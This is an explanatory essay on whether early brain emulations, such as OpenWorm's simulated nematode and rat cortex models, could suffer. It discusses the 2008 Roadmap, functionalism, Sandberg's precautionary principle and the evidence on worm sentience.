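# Why brain emulation researchers have set aside the risk that early emulations suffer

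## What brain emulation is, and why its advocates face a question about suffering

Whole brain emulation is the proposed copying of a nervous system into software. The copy would reproduce the original's internal workings as well as its behaviour, closely enough to function as the original did. When the nervous system is human, people often call the process uploading. No one has emulated a human brain. Researchers have so far built only early emulations, meaning partial, simplified or animal models on the way to a faithful human copy. One worry is that if a finished emulation would have a mind and could therefore suffer, the imperfect copies that come before it might suffer too, possibly without anyone noticing.

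Sentience, in this debate, means the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. Philosophers call this good or bad quality valence, and suffering is experience with strongly negative valence. A computer model could in principle process signals, and even learn, without having any such experiences, so the claim that an emulation could suffer needs an argument. Most advocates of emulation already accept a large part of that argument, because they believe that a mind depends on how a system is organised, not on what it is made of.

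### The 2008 Roadmap

The usual definition of brain emulation comes from *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a technical report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute that is still known as the Roadmap. The report presents and extends the results of a workshop that the institute held in May 2007 with specialists in computational neuroscience, brain scanning, computing and nanotechnology.

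Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom separate emulation from simulation. A simulation mimics outward results, while an emulation mimics the causal dynamics inside the system, at some chosen level of description. They also give a formal version. Suppose a system has a state x(t), receives inputs I and produces outputs O, so that

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)) and O(t) = g(x(t)).

A second system, with state X(t) and rules F and G, simulates the first if the same inputs and nearly the same starting state produce the same outputs within a tolerance. It emulates the first only if F is also the same rule as f, allowing for a one-to-one relabelling of the states. A giant table of a mouse's responses might simulate the mouse but could not emulate it. The strict definition is hard to apply to brains because they probably contain chaotic dynamics, in which tiny differences grow until two runs diverge. Even three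 neurons can behave chaotically. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a looser standard, which requires only that the model's errors be smaller than the noise already in the brain.

Recent accounts still emphasise inner causes. *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 launched* defines a brain emulation as a model that aims to match a brain's components and "internal, causal dynamics" at a chosen level of biophysical detail. In the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, Max Schons, who led the report project, counts large language models as simulators rather than emulations because, he says, they reproduce some human behaviour without the architecture that produces it in a brain.

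Sandberg and Bostrom divide brain emulation into three capabilities. Researchers first scan a brain, which in practice means preserving it, cutting it into sections and imaging them, most likely with an electron microscope. Software then interprets the images by tracing the cells, finding the synapses, identifying cell types and estimating how each part behaves. One result is a connectome, a map of the neurons and the synapses between them, though an emulation also needs the properties of those parts. Finally, a computer simulates the brain, together with a body and an environment for the body to act in.

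On their account, none of this requires anyone to understand the brain as a whole. A database of the brain's parts and the local rules by which they change would be enough, and they think it "entirely possible" that researchers could gather all of it and still not know how the parts produce consciousness. Not needing that understanding makes the engineering easier, but it makes the question of suffering harder, because a team could have a working copy of an animal's brain and no theory of what, if anything, the copy feels.

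In an interview published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the neuroscientist Randal Koene, who had attended the workshop, said that those involved largely agreed the Roadmap was not really a roadmap. He said it dealt almost entirely with collecting structural data and did not explicitly address how to work out the behaviour of an unknown system. The 2025 project partly meets his complaint by listing recording brain activity as a core capability, alongside reconstructing the wiring and building the digital model.

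### Eleven levels and six criteria

Sandberg and Bostrom described how much detail a copy might need by adapting a scale that John Fiala had introduced at the workshop. From level 4 on, each level includes everything in the previous level and adds more.

| Level | Name | What the model represents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Computational module | Information processing in high-level terms, as in classic AI |
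| 2 | Brain region connectivity | Each region as one module, linked to the others |
| 3 | Analog network population | Average activity of neurons or groups of neurons |
| 4 | Spiking neural network | The firing of neurons and the changing state of synapses |
| 5 | Electrophysiology | Ion channels, ion concentrations, currents and voltages |
| 6 | Metabolome | Concentrations of metabolites and neurotransmitters |
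| 7 | Proteome | Concentrations of proteins and levels of gene expression |
| 8 | States of protein complexes | How proteins join into larger structures |
| 9 | Distribution of complexes | Where those structures lie inside the cell |
| 10 | Single molecules | Positions and random behaviour of individual molecules |
| 11 | Quantum | Quantum interactions in and between molecules |

In an informal poll, workshop participants reached a rough consensus on levels 4 to 6. Two had more hope for coarser models, and two thought elements of levels 8 and 9 might be needed, at least at first. Level 4 includes the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, a simple model cell that sums its inputs, loses charge over time and fires when it reaches a threshold.

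The scale rests on an assumption that Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, which is that the brain has at least one level that can be described correctly without tracking the finer detail below it. An ordinary computer has such a level because its logic does not depend on the fine detail of its electric currents, but fluid turbulence has none. If the brain has none either, they say, whole brain emulation is infeasible. Philosophers of mind discuss a similar problem about grain, the level of detail at which two systems must match to share mental states. A level of detail that is enough to reproduce a mouse's behaviour may not be enough to reproduce its experience.

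The Roadmap notes that the first emulations may need finer detail than later ones, because researchers will not yet know what they can safely leave out. An early emulation could therefore be crude, as today's models are, or it could include excessive detail that later engineers would remove.

Sandberg and Bostrom also rank what would count as success:

- Criteria 1 and 2 concern data: a parts list and a complete scan, then a database that combines them.
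- Criterion 3 is a running model with basic activity typical of the species, such as slow-wave sleep or a waking state.
- Criterion 4 is the full range of behaviour and learning typical of the species.
- Criterion 5 is activity characteristic of one individual brain. With an animal, someone who knew it should be able to recognise it.
- Criterion 6 has three branches. Under 6a the emulation can fill a social role, such as a job. Under 6b it has subjective mental states of the same kind as the original brain would have had. Under 6c it is a continuation of the original person.

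Only 6b mentions experience. Sandberg and Bostrom include it "for completeness" but decline to examine any branch of criterion 6, citing the conceptual difficulty of consciousness. The workshop had also avoided ethics and the theory of mind, which Sandberg and Bostrom expected future workshops to address. MIRI's interviewer similarly told Koene that by "emulation" he meant 6a, to leave consciousness and personal identity out of the discussion.

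These are decisions about scope, and nobody who made them claimed that emulations would feel nothing. However, Sandberg and Bostrom say it is not obvious how far meeting criteria 4 and 5 would also satisfy 6b. They add that meeting criterion 3 at a fine enough resolution would imply some or all of the others, if mental states depend on the physical or functional facts in the way many philosophers suppose. A laboratory aiming only to emulate an awake, normally behaving mouse might then meet 6b without trying to.

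### Why the first emulations will be animals

The Roadmap has two phases. Researchers first develop the methods on partial scans and small models. Once an automated process can produce a working simulation from tissue, they apply it to larger and larger brains. The sequence begins with the roundworm *C. elegans*, whose 302 neurons biologists had mapped by 1986. An invertebrate that learns, such as a snail or an insect, comes next, followed by a mouse or rat, a larger mammal and finally a human being.

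Size is the obvious reason for this order. Animal brains are also easier to obtain, as Ars Technica's *If software looks like a brain and acts like a brain* points out. Animals also let researchers test the method. If they train a snail before scanning it, they can check whether the copy still gives the trained response, which is a simpler version of checking whether an uploaded person would keep their memories. Sandberg and Bostrom give larger mammals a similar role, which includes investigating safety concerns. If the plan works, the failures that come before a safe human emulation should happen in animals.

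Emulated animals could also replace living ones in medical and scientific experiments. But according to Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?*, Sandberg noted at a 2013 congress in New York that researchers will probably have to experiment on laboratory animals before they can build simulations accurate enough to replace them.

Progress along the sequence has been slow. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) says that researchers have only recently begun to succeed in simulating even a nematode's whole brain, after years of failed attempts.

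### Functionalism, and why uploading needs it

People who think software could feel usually rely on functionalism, the view that the causal roles of a system's parts determine its mental states, whatever the parts are made of. On this view, pain is whatever state tends to result from injury and to cause withdrawal, guarding of the wound and a wish for the state to end. Functionalists see no reason why silicon could not play that role as neurons do.

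Functionalists disagree about how closely a system must match your brain to have the same mental states as you. In *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, Pelczar distinguishes two main versions of functionalism. Input-output functionalists require only that the system's outputs depend on its inputs as your brain's do, regardless of what happens in between. Those whom Pelczar calls mainstream functionalists also require the internal organisation to match, down to the processing among individual neurons. He places both views between two more extreme positions. Behaviourists attribute a mind to anything with the right behavioural dispositions, and those he calls organicists, such as the philosopher Ned Block, think that a mind like ours requires a biological organism.

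The two kinds of functionalist disagree about a thought experiment known as Blockhead. In it, surgeons remove your brain and connect your body by radio to a computer running an enormous set of spreadsheets. For each possible state of your senses, the open sheet lists a signal to send to your muscles and the number of the sheet to open next. The entries make your body behave exactly as it would have with your brain in charge. An input-output functionalist accepts that this system has a mind, but a mainstream functionalist denies it because looking up rows in a table is nothing like what a brain does. Pelczar defends a form of the input-output view but describes the stricter view as dominant.

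The best-known version of the strict view is David Chalmers's principle of organisational invariance, under which two systems with the same fine-grained functional organisation have the same experiences. Chalmers supports it with thought experiments in which artificial parts gradually replace neurons. He claims that the laws of nature tie experience to organisation, not that experience is nothing more than organisation. That tie would be enough for an upload with the same organisation as the original brain to have the same experiences.

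A finished emulation would satisfy both kinds of functionalist, because it would match the brain in both its internal workings and its input-output behavior. They may disagree about early emulations. A functionalist who cares about wiring will consider a bodiless model that follows a real connectome a stronger candidate for having mental states than a lifelike robot mouse with unrelated software, while an input-output functionalist may rank them the other way round. Both of Pelczar's definitions include a clause stating that systems with similar properties of the relevant sort have correspondingly similar mental states. A functionalist who accepts that clause cannot dismiss a copy merely because it is imperfect, and has to say how far it falls short and in which respects.

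For some purposes, someone could favour emulation without holding any of these views. Sandberg and Bostrom say that success up to 6a, the emulation that can do a job, seems to need no strong metaphysical assumptions. A drug company that wants a virtual mouse, or an employer that wants a virtual engineer, can remain neutral about consciousness. Criterion 6b, however, assumes multiple realizability, the claim that different physical systems can have the same mental state. Anyone who expects to wake up as an upload relies on that assumption. Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, quotes a later passage in which Sandberg lists functionalism among the philosophical issues on which the feasibility of emulation depends. Chomanski also reports the converse point, from the philosopher Eric Mandelbaum, that if consciousness arises from the particular exchange between electrical and chemical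 signals in neurons, a copy would have to reproduce the brain in much finer detail than advocates suppose to have any chance of being conscious.

Some advocates state the commitment outright. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) say that mental states can arise on many physical substrates, given the right computational structures and processes, and that "sufficiently high-fidelity human brain emulations would be conscious." They think that such an emulation could amount to survival for the person copied. They reject integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to the causal structure of the physical machine rather than to the program it runs. In *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity“ Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, Linssen and Koene (2025) write that a detailed enough brain simulation "would experience sensations" when it runs.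 They treat feasibility as an axiom and leave the debates on consciousness outside their scope.

Bostrom and Shulman tentatively offer two propositions that affect the early copies. They think many animals, including dogs, pigs, monkeys and crows, are more likely than not conscious. They also propose that significant degrees of consciousness require significant computation and complexity. An advocate could accept everything they say about human uploads and still doubt that a copied worm feels much, but would find it harder to doubt that a copied pig does.

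### Sandberg's argument about virtual animals

The Roadmap left ethics for later. Six years on, Sandberg (2014), who had co-written it, asked in *Ethics of brain emulations* how researchers should treat virtual animals whose moral status is uncertain. He had run neural network simulations himself, and in Live Science's *Uploading the Mind* he recalled switching off his office computer one evening, realising that he was deleting a network, and wondering whether he had killed something. He decided that the network was simpler than the metabolism of the bacteria under his shoes, but that a sufficiently complex one might deserve concern.

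Sandberg's central example is a laboratory mouse. If pinching the tail of a living mouse is cruel, he writes, "the same cruel impulse is present in pinching the simulated tail" of an emulated one. Taken literally, that sentence is about the person doing the pinching, and it could be true even if the emulated mouse felt nothing. The case for protecting the mouse itself depends on a further claim, that an emulated animal might have a mind if emulation is possible at all. Sandberg expects no agreement on whether software can suffer, and no easy way to prove it, so he recommends assuming that emulated animals can suffer rather than risk inflicting pain.

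Under the resulting rule, the principle of assuming the most, researchers should assume that an emulated system "could have the same mental properties as the original system" and treat it accordingly, as quoted in BioEdge's *Great suffering software!*. Because the rule says "could", a researcher can follow it while thinking it unlikely that the emulation feels anything. The rule also requires treating an emulated animal as well as the living animal it copies. Ars Technica therefore expects little concern about emulated worms and insects, since laboratories face few restrictions on using living invertebrates.

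Evidence can override the assumption. Sandberg writes in the paper that emulations should be treated like the corresponding animal "absent countervailing evidence", and he gave Ars Technica two examples of what might count. If the model's electrical activity did not resemble the real animal's, he said, the model would not be close at all. Activity resembling an epileptic seizure would also suggest that consciousness was absent, although a model that produced it would be getting close to something worrying. No simulation at the time worried him, but he expected that to change within a few years.

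He draws several precautions from the principle. Researchers could give virtual mice virtual painkillers, which might work better than real ones because a programmer can remove the signals that correspond to pain. They could also build the model without pain systems. Gizmodo reports that at the New York congress he also called for virtual animals to have a good quality of life and raised the ethics of ending their existence.

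To give an emulation painkillers by removing its pain signals, a programmer has to know which signals those are, but one attraction of emulation was that it could work without such understanding. Removing a mouse's pain systems also makes the emulation less faithful and useless for testing analgesics. Ars Technica adds that pain may not be an animal's only source of suffering.

Sandberg thinks some relevant evidence will arrive eventually. Researchers could ask a human emulation whether it feels conscious or is in pain, and he expects the answers to be philosophically informative. But the human emulation comes last, after emulations of worms, insects, mice and larger mammals, which cannot answer such questions.

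The philosopher Thomas Metzinger took a harder line, arguing in 2003 that creating conscious software would be deeply unethical. He compared the first conscious machines to infants whom scientists had deliberately engineered to have cognitive and emotional deficits, and who would experience those deficits with no one to represent them on an ethics committee. Chomanski groups him with John Basl and Sander Beckers, who also suspect that engineering errors might cause suffering on a vast scale and that researchers might fail to recognise it. Metzinger wants to ban research into artificial consciousness, while Basl favours more modest safeguards. Sandberg is closer to Basl, since he wants the experiments to continue with precautions.

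### Grounds for setting the worry aside

A researcher who wants to build an emulated fly or mouse without Sandberg's precautions has several replies available.

- The model is too crude. It leaves out so much of the animal that nothing in it could feel.
- The animal is not sentient. A perfect copy of a creature that feels nothing will also feel nothing.
- A simulation is not the real thing. Software can represent pain in complete detail without any pain occurring.
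- The problem is decades away. No emulation that could suffer will exist soon, so the matter can wait.
- The question belongs to others, such as philosophers, regulators or a later workshop.

One might believe that no suffering occurs because early emulations are too crude to suffer, the original organism is not sentient, or simulated suffering is not real suffering. The arguments that emulation is still far off, or that its ethics is someone else's job, leave suffering possible and concern only when to act and who should do it. The distance can also be a reason to act now. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* treats it as an advantage, because people who do not yet depend on useful emulations have no incentive to discount the emulations' interests.

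Explicit statements of these grounds are few, scattered and often made in passing. People more often say nothing, or note that the question is outside their scope, than give an argument. Some researchers reject these grounds altogether. Sandberg, himself a former modeller, called for "computational modellers to safeguard against software suffering", according to the publisher's release for his paper, *Can software suffer?* (2014).

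The consistency test checks whether each reason for setting aside the risk would also refute the claim that a finished emulation has a mind. For example, a researcher might say that an emulated mouse cannot suffer because it is just numbers in a computer. A finished human emulation would also be numbers in a computer, so if the reason is good, the upload has no mind either, and the researcher must give up one of the two claims. A reason can pass the test and still be false, since a person can be consistent but mistaken about what flies feel. The test applies only to people who claim that a finished emulation would have a mind. Block can say that software feels nothing without contradicting himself, and so can a neuroscientist who models fly brains to understand flies and has never claimed that a person could live on as software.

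## OpenWorm: a simulated nematode and the claim that worms do not feel

The Roadmap's sequence begins with *C. elegans*, a roundworm about a millimetre long. Since 2011, volunteers have been trying to copy this worm into software through OpenWorm, an open-source project that aims to build the world's first virtual organism. The worm has about 1,000 cells, 302 of which are neurons. It finds food and mates, lays eggs, and avoids toxins and predators. In its *Frequently Asked Questions*, OpenWorm explains that it chose *C. elegans* over simpler animals because biologists have collected far more data on it, including a full wiring diagram.

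*The OpenWorm Project*, a 2015 article, sets two long-term goals. The simulated worm should behave so much like a living one that recordings of the two are statistically indistinguishable, and the simulation should be a faithful biological model. A simulation in Sandberg and Bostrom's sense could meet the first goal, but the second requires what they call an emulation. Stephen Larson, one of the founders, described the same ambition in talks that the grantmaker Open Philanthropy summarised in *Discussions with Dr. Stephen Larson, 2019-2020*. He said OpenWorm aims to match events inside the simulated worm to measurements of the real nervous system.

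According to a history by OpenWorm, the project began on 1 January 2010, when the software engineer Giovanni Idili tweeted a new year's resolution to simulate the worm's whole brain. Larson, then a PhD student in San Diego, pitched the idea in a short public talk that August, and early in 2011 he and Idili founded OpenWorm with another engineer, Matteo Cantarelli. They soon began working with two Russian researchers who already had their own worm model. In 2014 the project raised $121,000 on Kickstarter.

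Before OpenWorm, groups in Oregon and Tokyo planned full models of the worm in the late 1990s but did not finish them. Around 2004 a team in Hiroshima made a simulated worm back away from a poke on the head. The team did not know how strongly the real neurons were connected, so it used machine learning to find connection strengths that produced the behaviour. Asterisk's *We Can, Must, and Will Simulate Nematode Brains* describes incomplete grounding in biology as a recurring theme of these attempts. OpenWorm has filled gaps in a similar way. Larson explained at an open day in London in 2018 that contributors had used machine learning to search for settings that would let the model crawl forwards, according to the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre's *OpenWorm* (2018).

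### What the simulation reproduces and what it lacks

OpenWorm's software has two main parts. A program called c302 builds a model of the nervous system from the published connectome and calculates how the voltage in each neuron changes. The neurons drive 95 model muscles along the body wall, and each muscle produces force as its calcium level rises. A second program, Sibernetic, represents the worm's soft body and its surroundings as about 100,000 particles. The muscles pull on the particles, which sends a wave of bending along the body and makes the worm crawl.

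In its February roadmap, OpenWorm (2026) reports that the model's standard run simulates 15 milliseconds of the worm's life. It also reports that the model's speed, body curvature and wave frequency are within 15 per cent of the values for real worms, although the same roadmap lists the project's automated validation tools as broken. An earlier release produced a video of five simulated seconds, but by February the video software ran out of memory after two. The table compares the February model with OpenWorm's planned additions.

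| Feature | Model in February 2026 | Planned |
|---|---|---|
| Cells | 397 (302 neurons and 95 muscles) | All 959 non-reproductive cells |
| Neurons | 302 identical neurons | 128 distinct classes |
| Synapses | One baseline strength | Strengths fitted one by one |
| Signals from body to neurons | None | Touch and stretch |
| Slow chemical modulation | None | 31,479 interactions between peptides and receptors |

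The most important gap for the question of suffering is that the neurons in the February model receive no signals from the body. They send commands to the muscles, but they would not detect a virtual object striking the worm. OpenWorm aims to add this feedback by December 2026, for a milestone it calls "The Worm Can Feel and Modulate". "Feel" here means that touch receptors would detect a tap near the head and the worm would start to reverse within a second. Larson had named the same reflex as the project's next goal at the 2018 open day.

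Larson told Open Philanthropy that no model yet captured even 50 per cent of the biological behaviour of the worm's nervous system, partly because biologists were only starting to measure that behaviour well enough. He said a very simple network can make a virtual worm crawl forwards, but the network must be retrained to make the worm crawl backwards, and even then nobody knows whether it reverses for the same reasons as a real worm. He doubted that leaky integrate-and-fire neurons or similar simple models would be enough. Almost none of the worm's neurons produce the all-or-nothing spikes that these models imitate. He thought the burden of proof was on anyone who claims a simplification is safe.

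He was talking about how much computing power a nervous system represents, and a model could need more or less detail to feel something than to reproduce behaviour. But recent experiments support his caution about what a wiring diagram leaves out. In a 2026 study at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), described in an account reposted by SoylentNews, Talya Kramer, Steven Flavell and their colleagues recorded ten neurons as worms steered by smell. The neurons fired in an orderly sequence, from forward movement through a reversal and a turn and back to forward movement. When the researchers removed the chemical signal tyramine from one neuron, both the sequence and the steering were largely disrupted. A model without slow chemical modulation has nothing that could perform tyramine's function.

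Other teams have built more detailed neurons. OpenWorm intends to borrow ion channels from BAAIWorm, a model that Zhao and colleagues published in 2024. The philosopher Ralph Stefan Weir observes in *What It's Like To Be A Worm* (2026) that OpenWorm is still a work in progress after 15 years.

Lifelike movement can also make a model look more faithful than it is. In *The digital sphinx*, Tuthill (2026) and three colleagues, including Bingni Brunton, connected a *C. elegans* connectome to a virtual fruit fly's body. The worm's wiring received the fly's sensory information, and an artificial neural network learned by trial and error to translate the worm's motor signals into movements of the fly's legs. The hybrid walked very realistically, but its makers call it biologically meaningless because the trained network could produce good walking from wiring that evolved for a legless animal. Watching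 a virtual worm or fly therefore won't show whether it has the original's inner workings, so a functionalist who cares about those workings has to look inside the model.

### "Simply a program"

OpenWorm's members have said very little in public about whether the simulated worm could feel. The plainest answer comes from a thread on the project's public mailing list, *Is the OpenWorm conscious?*, which a user started in August 2016. The user had read about theories that tie consciousness to the brain's electromagnetic field, and asked whether the virtual worm was conscious and could make decisions on its own.

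Vardaan Bhat replied on 11 August that it was not. He wrote that an "input-output" mechanism still controlled the worm, as in any other computer program, and that it was "not a sentient being, but simply a program."

Bhat did not state his connection with OpenWorm, and the project's *Board of Directors* page does not name him among the directors, operations staff or senior contributors. He may have been a volunteer, or just someone who read the list. It would be wrong to quote his quick reply to a stranger as OpenWorm's position, and the project does not seem to have one. Its FAQ has no entry on consciousness, and when the same user raised the subject in a separate thread, Stephen, evidently Larson, left it to others to decide whether the finished worm would be conscious.

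In May 2017 the user also returned to the original thread and asked whether the team could make the worm sentient, or whether there was an ethical concern. The user guessed that most people on the list wanted to see a sentient worm. Nobody in the thread replied.

Bhat's remark about inputs and outputs does not distinguish the software from the animal, because a living worm also turns inputs into outputs. Sandberg and Bostrom's formal definition describes an original and its copy in the same terms. OpenWorm does not work like Blockhead, which only looks up its responses, though Bhat may have had something like that in mind. According to OpenWorm's FAQ, the programmers simulate the interactions between neurons that make up how the worm "thinks", rather than instructing the worm what to do and when.

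The remaining argument is that the worm is simply a program. A finished human emulation would also be a program, so this argument fails the consistency test, as does Stevan Harnad's comparison with a simulated waterfall, which is not wet. Bhat may be consistent, since he did not claim that an uploaded person would have a mind, but an advocate of uploading cannot consistently give the same answer.

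One could read him more charitably as saying that this particular program was too simple to be sentient. On that reading, he left open that a better program might feel, and his reason passes the test. It would also weaken with each part OpenWorm adds.

An advocate of uploading could instead tell the user that *C. elegans* itself feels nothing. This claim easily passes the consistency test, because it is about an animal rather than software and has no bearing on whether a copied human being would have a mind. Whether it is true depends on the evidence about worms.

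### The evidence on whether worms feel

The neuroethologist Andrew Barron and the philosopher Colin Klein made the best-known argument for distinguishing worms from more complex invertebrates. They argued in 2016 that insects have subjective experience and nematodes do not. They start from a theory of vertebrate consciousness that Weir traces to the neuroscientist Bjorn Merker. According to this theory, basic experience depends mainly on the midbrain, which combines information into a single representation of the animal in its environment. Children born with little or no cortex still have some abilities that normally involve consciousness, as do cats and rodents whose cortex experimenters have removed.

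Barron and Klein then argue that the insect brain does the same job with different structures. The central complex tracks where the insect is facing and how it is moving, and other structures help it select actions from memory. If doing this job is enough for experience in vertebrates, it should be enough in insects. *C. elegans* has no known region that combines spatial information and organises movement in this way, so the argument gives no reason to think that worms feel anything.

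Functionalists can use this argument unchanged because it compares what brains do, not what they are made of. If the worm lacks the relevant function, a faithful copy lacks it too. But Barron and Klein's case for insects requires only that a midbrain-like system be sufficient for experience. To conclude that worms feel nothing, they also need such a system to be necessary, and the evidence from children and animals without a cortex does not show that. The midbrain theory is also disputed. The neuroscientist Brian Key thinks that sentience depends on structures found only in the mammalian cortex, which would rule out both worms and fish. The psychologist Arthur Reber argues that even bacteria may be sentient.

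The behavioural evidence is less clear. Worms have nociceptors, nerve cells that detect harmful stimuli, and they move away from damaging heat. Pryor and colleagues found in 2007 that morphine changes how quickly worms respond to heat, and that the size of the effect depends on the dose. In a person, this would suggest pain relief, but in worms the drug could be slowing a reflex that involves no feeling. Nociceptors can trigger withdrawal without pain, as they do through the human spinal cord, and the worm's escape from heat is highly stereotyped.

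Researchers have paid more attention to a behaviour called the motivational trade-off, in which an animal weighs one need against another. In the experiments that Weir describes, a worm has to cross a barrier of concentrated fructose or copper ions, both harmful to it, to reach a smell that signals food. Whether it crosses depends on the strength of the barrier and the smell, and on how recently it has eaten. The psychologist Michel Cabanac proposed that sentience evolved to make such choices possible, by letting an animal compare its drives on a common scale of pleasure and pain. If he was right about that, worms ought to be sentient, although Cabanac himself thought that sentience began with the common ancestors of reptiles, birds and mammals.

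The philosopher Elizabeth Irvine reversed this reasoning in 2020. She argued that a nervous system of 302 neurons is too simple for consciousness, so if worms make trade-offs, trade-offs must be poor evidence of sentience. Citing her paper to show that worms feel nothing would be circular, because her conclusion about trade-offs relies on the premise that worms are too simple to be conscious.

When a worm meets the repellent chemical octanol on its way to possible food, its response depends on whether it is hungry. Oressia Zalucki, working with Key and the philosopher Deborah Brown, used earlier experiments to piece together a circuit of five neurons that could produce this trade-off. Two sensory neurons detect the food and the octanol, two more adjust the response, and a fifth passes the command to the motor neurons. Similar circuits in mammals control the stretch reflex in the spinal cord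 and unconscious processing in the retina.

This is better evidence than a neuron count because it explains a supposed sign of feeling without appealing to feeling. But it covers only one trade-off and five of the worm's 302 neurons. It removes a reason to believe worms are sentient and leaves open whether the rest of the nervous system could produce sentience. Simon Brown and Jonathan Birch have suggested keeping such trade-offs as a marker of sentience but making the test stricter, for example by requiring the animal to weigh future risks and combine information from many sources.

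Worms have some lasting internal states, which would be harder to explain as reflexes. They appear to have true sleep, certain anaesthetics change their behaviour as a whole, and hunger alters their response to octanol. But a thermostat with a night setting also has a lasting internal state, and none of these findings shows that being hungry or anaesthetised is good or bad for the worm. No one knows whether *C. elegans* can attend to one thing over another, and it seems to have at most a limited internal map of its own body or the objects around it.

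Standard checklists do not settle whether worms feel. In 2021 Birch and colleagues proposed eight markers of sentience, and they count clear signs of just three as "substantial evidence" that an animal is sentient. Worms arguably show four: nociceptors, brain regions that integrate information, a response to painkillers and associative learning. Birch's team was not persuaded that worms make real trade-offs, because one reflex might be suppressing another. Other reviewers doubt that worms have shown enough long-term learning. Irvine would say that a list on which such a simple animal scores well needs revising, but a defender of the list would reply that she is assuming worms do not feel.

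People disagree about the probability that nematodes are sentient. Critics have called estimates below 1 per cent wildly overconfident, given that worms have nociceptors. The usual reply is that nociceptors are weak evidence of sentience unless their signals reach some central process. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as sentience. If almost any internal state counts, nearly everything has a probability above 1 per cent, but those states may matter very little. No experiment has measured the probability, and any estimate depends mostly on how much weight a person gives to simplicity, behaviour and different theories of consciousness.

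### What a copy of the worm inherits

If functionalism is true, this uncertainty also applies to the software, since a faithful copy has the same organisation as the worm. Someone who is sure of functionalism and thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that worms are sentient should also think there is a 5 per cent chance that a perfect OpenWorm would be. Doubts about functionalism or the quality of the copy lower this figure, but not to zero.

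The following calculation is an illustration. Nobody has estimated these numbers, and readers can put in their own. Suppose that

- the probability that *C. elegans* is sentient is 0.05;
- the probability that functionalism is true, if the worm is sentient, is 0.7;
- the probability that the model keeps whatever matters for sentience, if both of those hold, is 0.02.

Multiplying them gives the probability that a run of the model is sentient:

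0.05 × 0.7 × 0.02 = 0.0007, or about 1 in 1,400.

If a laboratory runs the model a million times, the expected number of sentient runs is 1,000,000 × 0.0007 = 700. This would be a forecast that about 700 runs will feel something if each run had its own independent 0.0007 chance of being sentient. The number of sentient runs would then almost certainly fall between 600 and 800.

The million runs use the same model, and the three uncertainties concern facts that are the same for every run: what worms are like, whether functionalism is true and what the model leaves out. So if one run is sentient, the others very probably are too. On these numbers, there is a 99.93 per cent chance that none of the runs feels anything and a 0.07 per cent chance that all of them do. The expected number of sentient runs is still 700, but that outcome is unlikely.

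How much this matters depends on one's attitude to risk. Someone who cares only about the expected amount of suffering will treat the two cases alike. Someone who mainly wants to avoid causing any suffering will find the correlated case far less worrying, because the project will almost certainly cause none. Someone who fears large disasters will find it more worrying, because if one run involves suffering, all million do. The correlation also means that a laboratory learns nothing about the risk by running the model again, whereas one good experiment on living worms could change the estimate for every run.

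The calculation covers only the capacity for good or bad experience, and a worm with that capacity might never suffer during its simulated life. The simulated time is also small for now. A million runs of 15 milliseconds add up to a little over four hours, and the expected sentient time is about ten seconds.

OpenWorm is working to raise the third number. A value of 0.02 might suit a model with identical neurons and no signals from its body. If OpenWorm completes its plans and the value rises to 0.5, the probability for each run rises to 0.0175 and the expected number of sentient runs in a million to 17,500, even if nobody has learned anything new about worms. On these assumptions, doubt about the worm keeps the probability for each run from exceeding 0.035, however good the model gets.

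The calculation also assumes that errors in a model can only remove sentience. An error might instead produce a state that no living worm has, which is closer to what Metzinger feared. This seems unlikely in a model as simple as OpenWorm's, but a low probability that living worms are sentient would not rule it out.

*Minds that May Matter*, in the Harvard Political Review, uses OpenWorm to ask whether society should regulate research on simulated animals as it regulates research on real ones. Equal treatment would change little for a simulated worm, since few rules protect living worms. Larson hopes that a good enough model could become a virtual research animal. An advocate of uploading who thinks living worms are very unlikely to feel can consistently run OpenWorm for that reason, but would need separate evidence about flies before concluding the same about a simulated fly.

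## Models of mammalian cortex: too crude to feel?

Most people who think any animals feel pain think rats and mice do. Drug companies test painkillers on rodents because they expect people to respond similarly. Francis Colpaert and colleagues found in 2001 that rats with arthritis drank more of a solution containing the painkiller fentanyl than healthy rats did, which is hard to explain as a reflex. According to GeekWire, Christof Koch of the Allen Institute, a research organisation in Seattle, has told an audience that mice are conscious. But he also calls himself a panpsychist, someone who thinks consciousness is widespread in nature.

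OpenWorm's contributors can argue that living worms may not feel, but people who simulate rats and mice can't plausibly say the same of their animals. If they accept functionalism and still want to run their models without precautions, they have to argue that the models leave out too much of the animal to feel anything.

### The rat and mouse simulations

The cortex is the outer layer of a mammal's brain and handles much of its perception, planning and memory. The neuroscientist Henry Markram founded the Blue Brain Project in Lausanne in 2005 to rebuild a small piece of cortex from laboratory data. In *Out of the Blue*, Lehrer (2008) described the project's computer as four refrigerator-sized boxes of IBM microchips that could perform 22.8 trillion operations a second, and asked whether a supercomputer could produce a brain that thinks, remembers and makes decisions.

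Markram and dozens of colleagues published their reconstruction in *Cell* in October 2015. They had recorded from a sample of neurons in young rats, traced their branches, and sorted them into 207 types by shape and electrical behaviour. Software packed about 31,000 digital neurons into a virtual block of 0.29 cubic millimetres, representing part of the cortex that processes touch, and predicted about 37 million synapses from where the branches came close together. Nobody had mapped those synapses in a real animal, so the block models the cortex of young rats in general, not that of any one rat.

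Each neuron in the block is a multicompartment model, which divides the neuron's branches into short segments and uses equations for the ion channels in the membrane to calculate the voltage in every segment at every time step. Such models are level 5 on the Roadmap's scale. Leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, which have no branches, are level 4. When the team varied the simulated calcium level, the neurons switched abruptly between firing together and firing more independently.

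*Modeling and simulation of neocortical micro- and mesocircuitry* describes a later rat model in the same line of work, which covers all of the touch-processing cortex except the region that serves the whiskers. Because the modelled tissue normally receives signals from the rest of the brain, the modellers added a substitute for the missing input. The simulated tissue then behaved much as real tissue does in a living animal, and the team used it to reproduce five published studies of rodent cortex.

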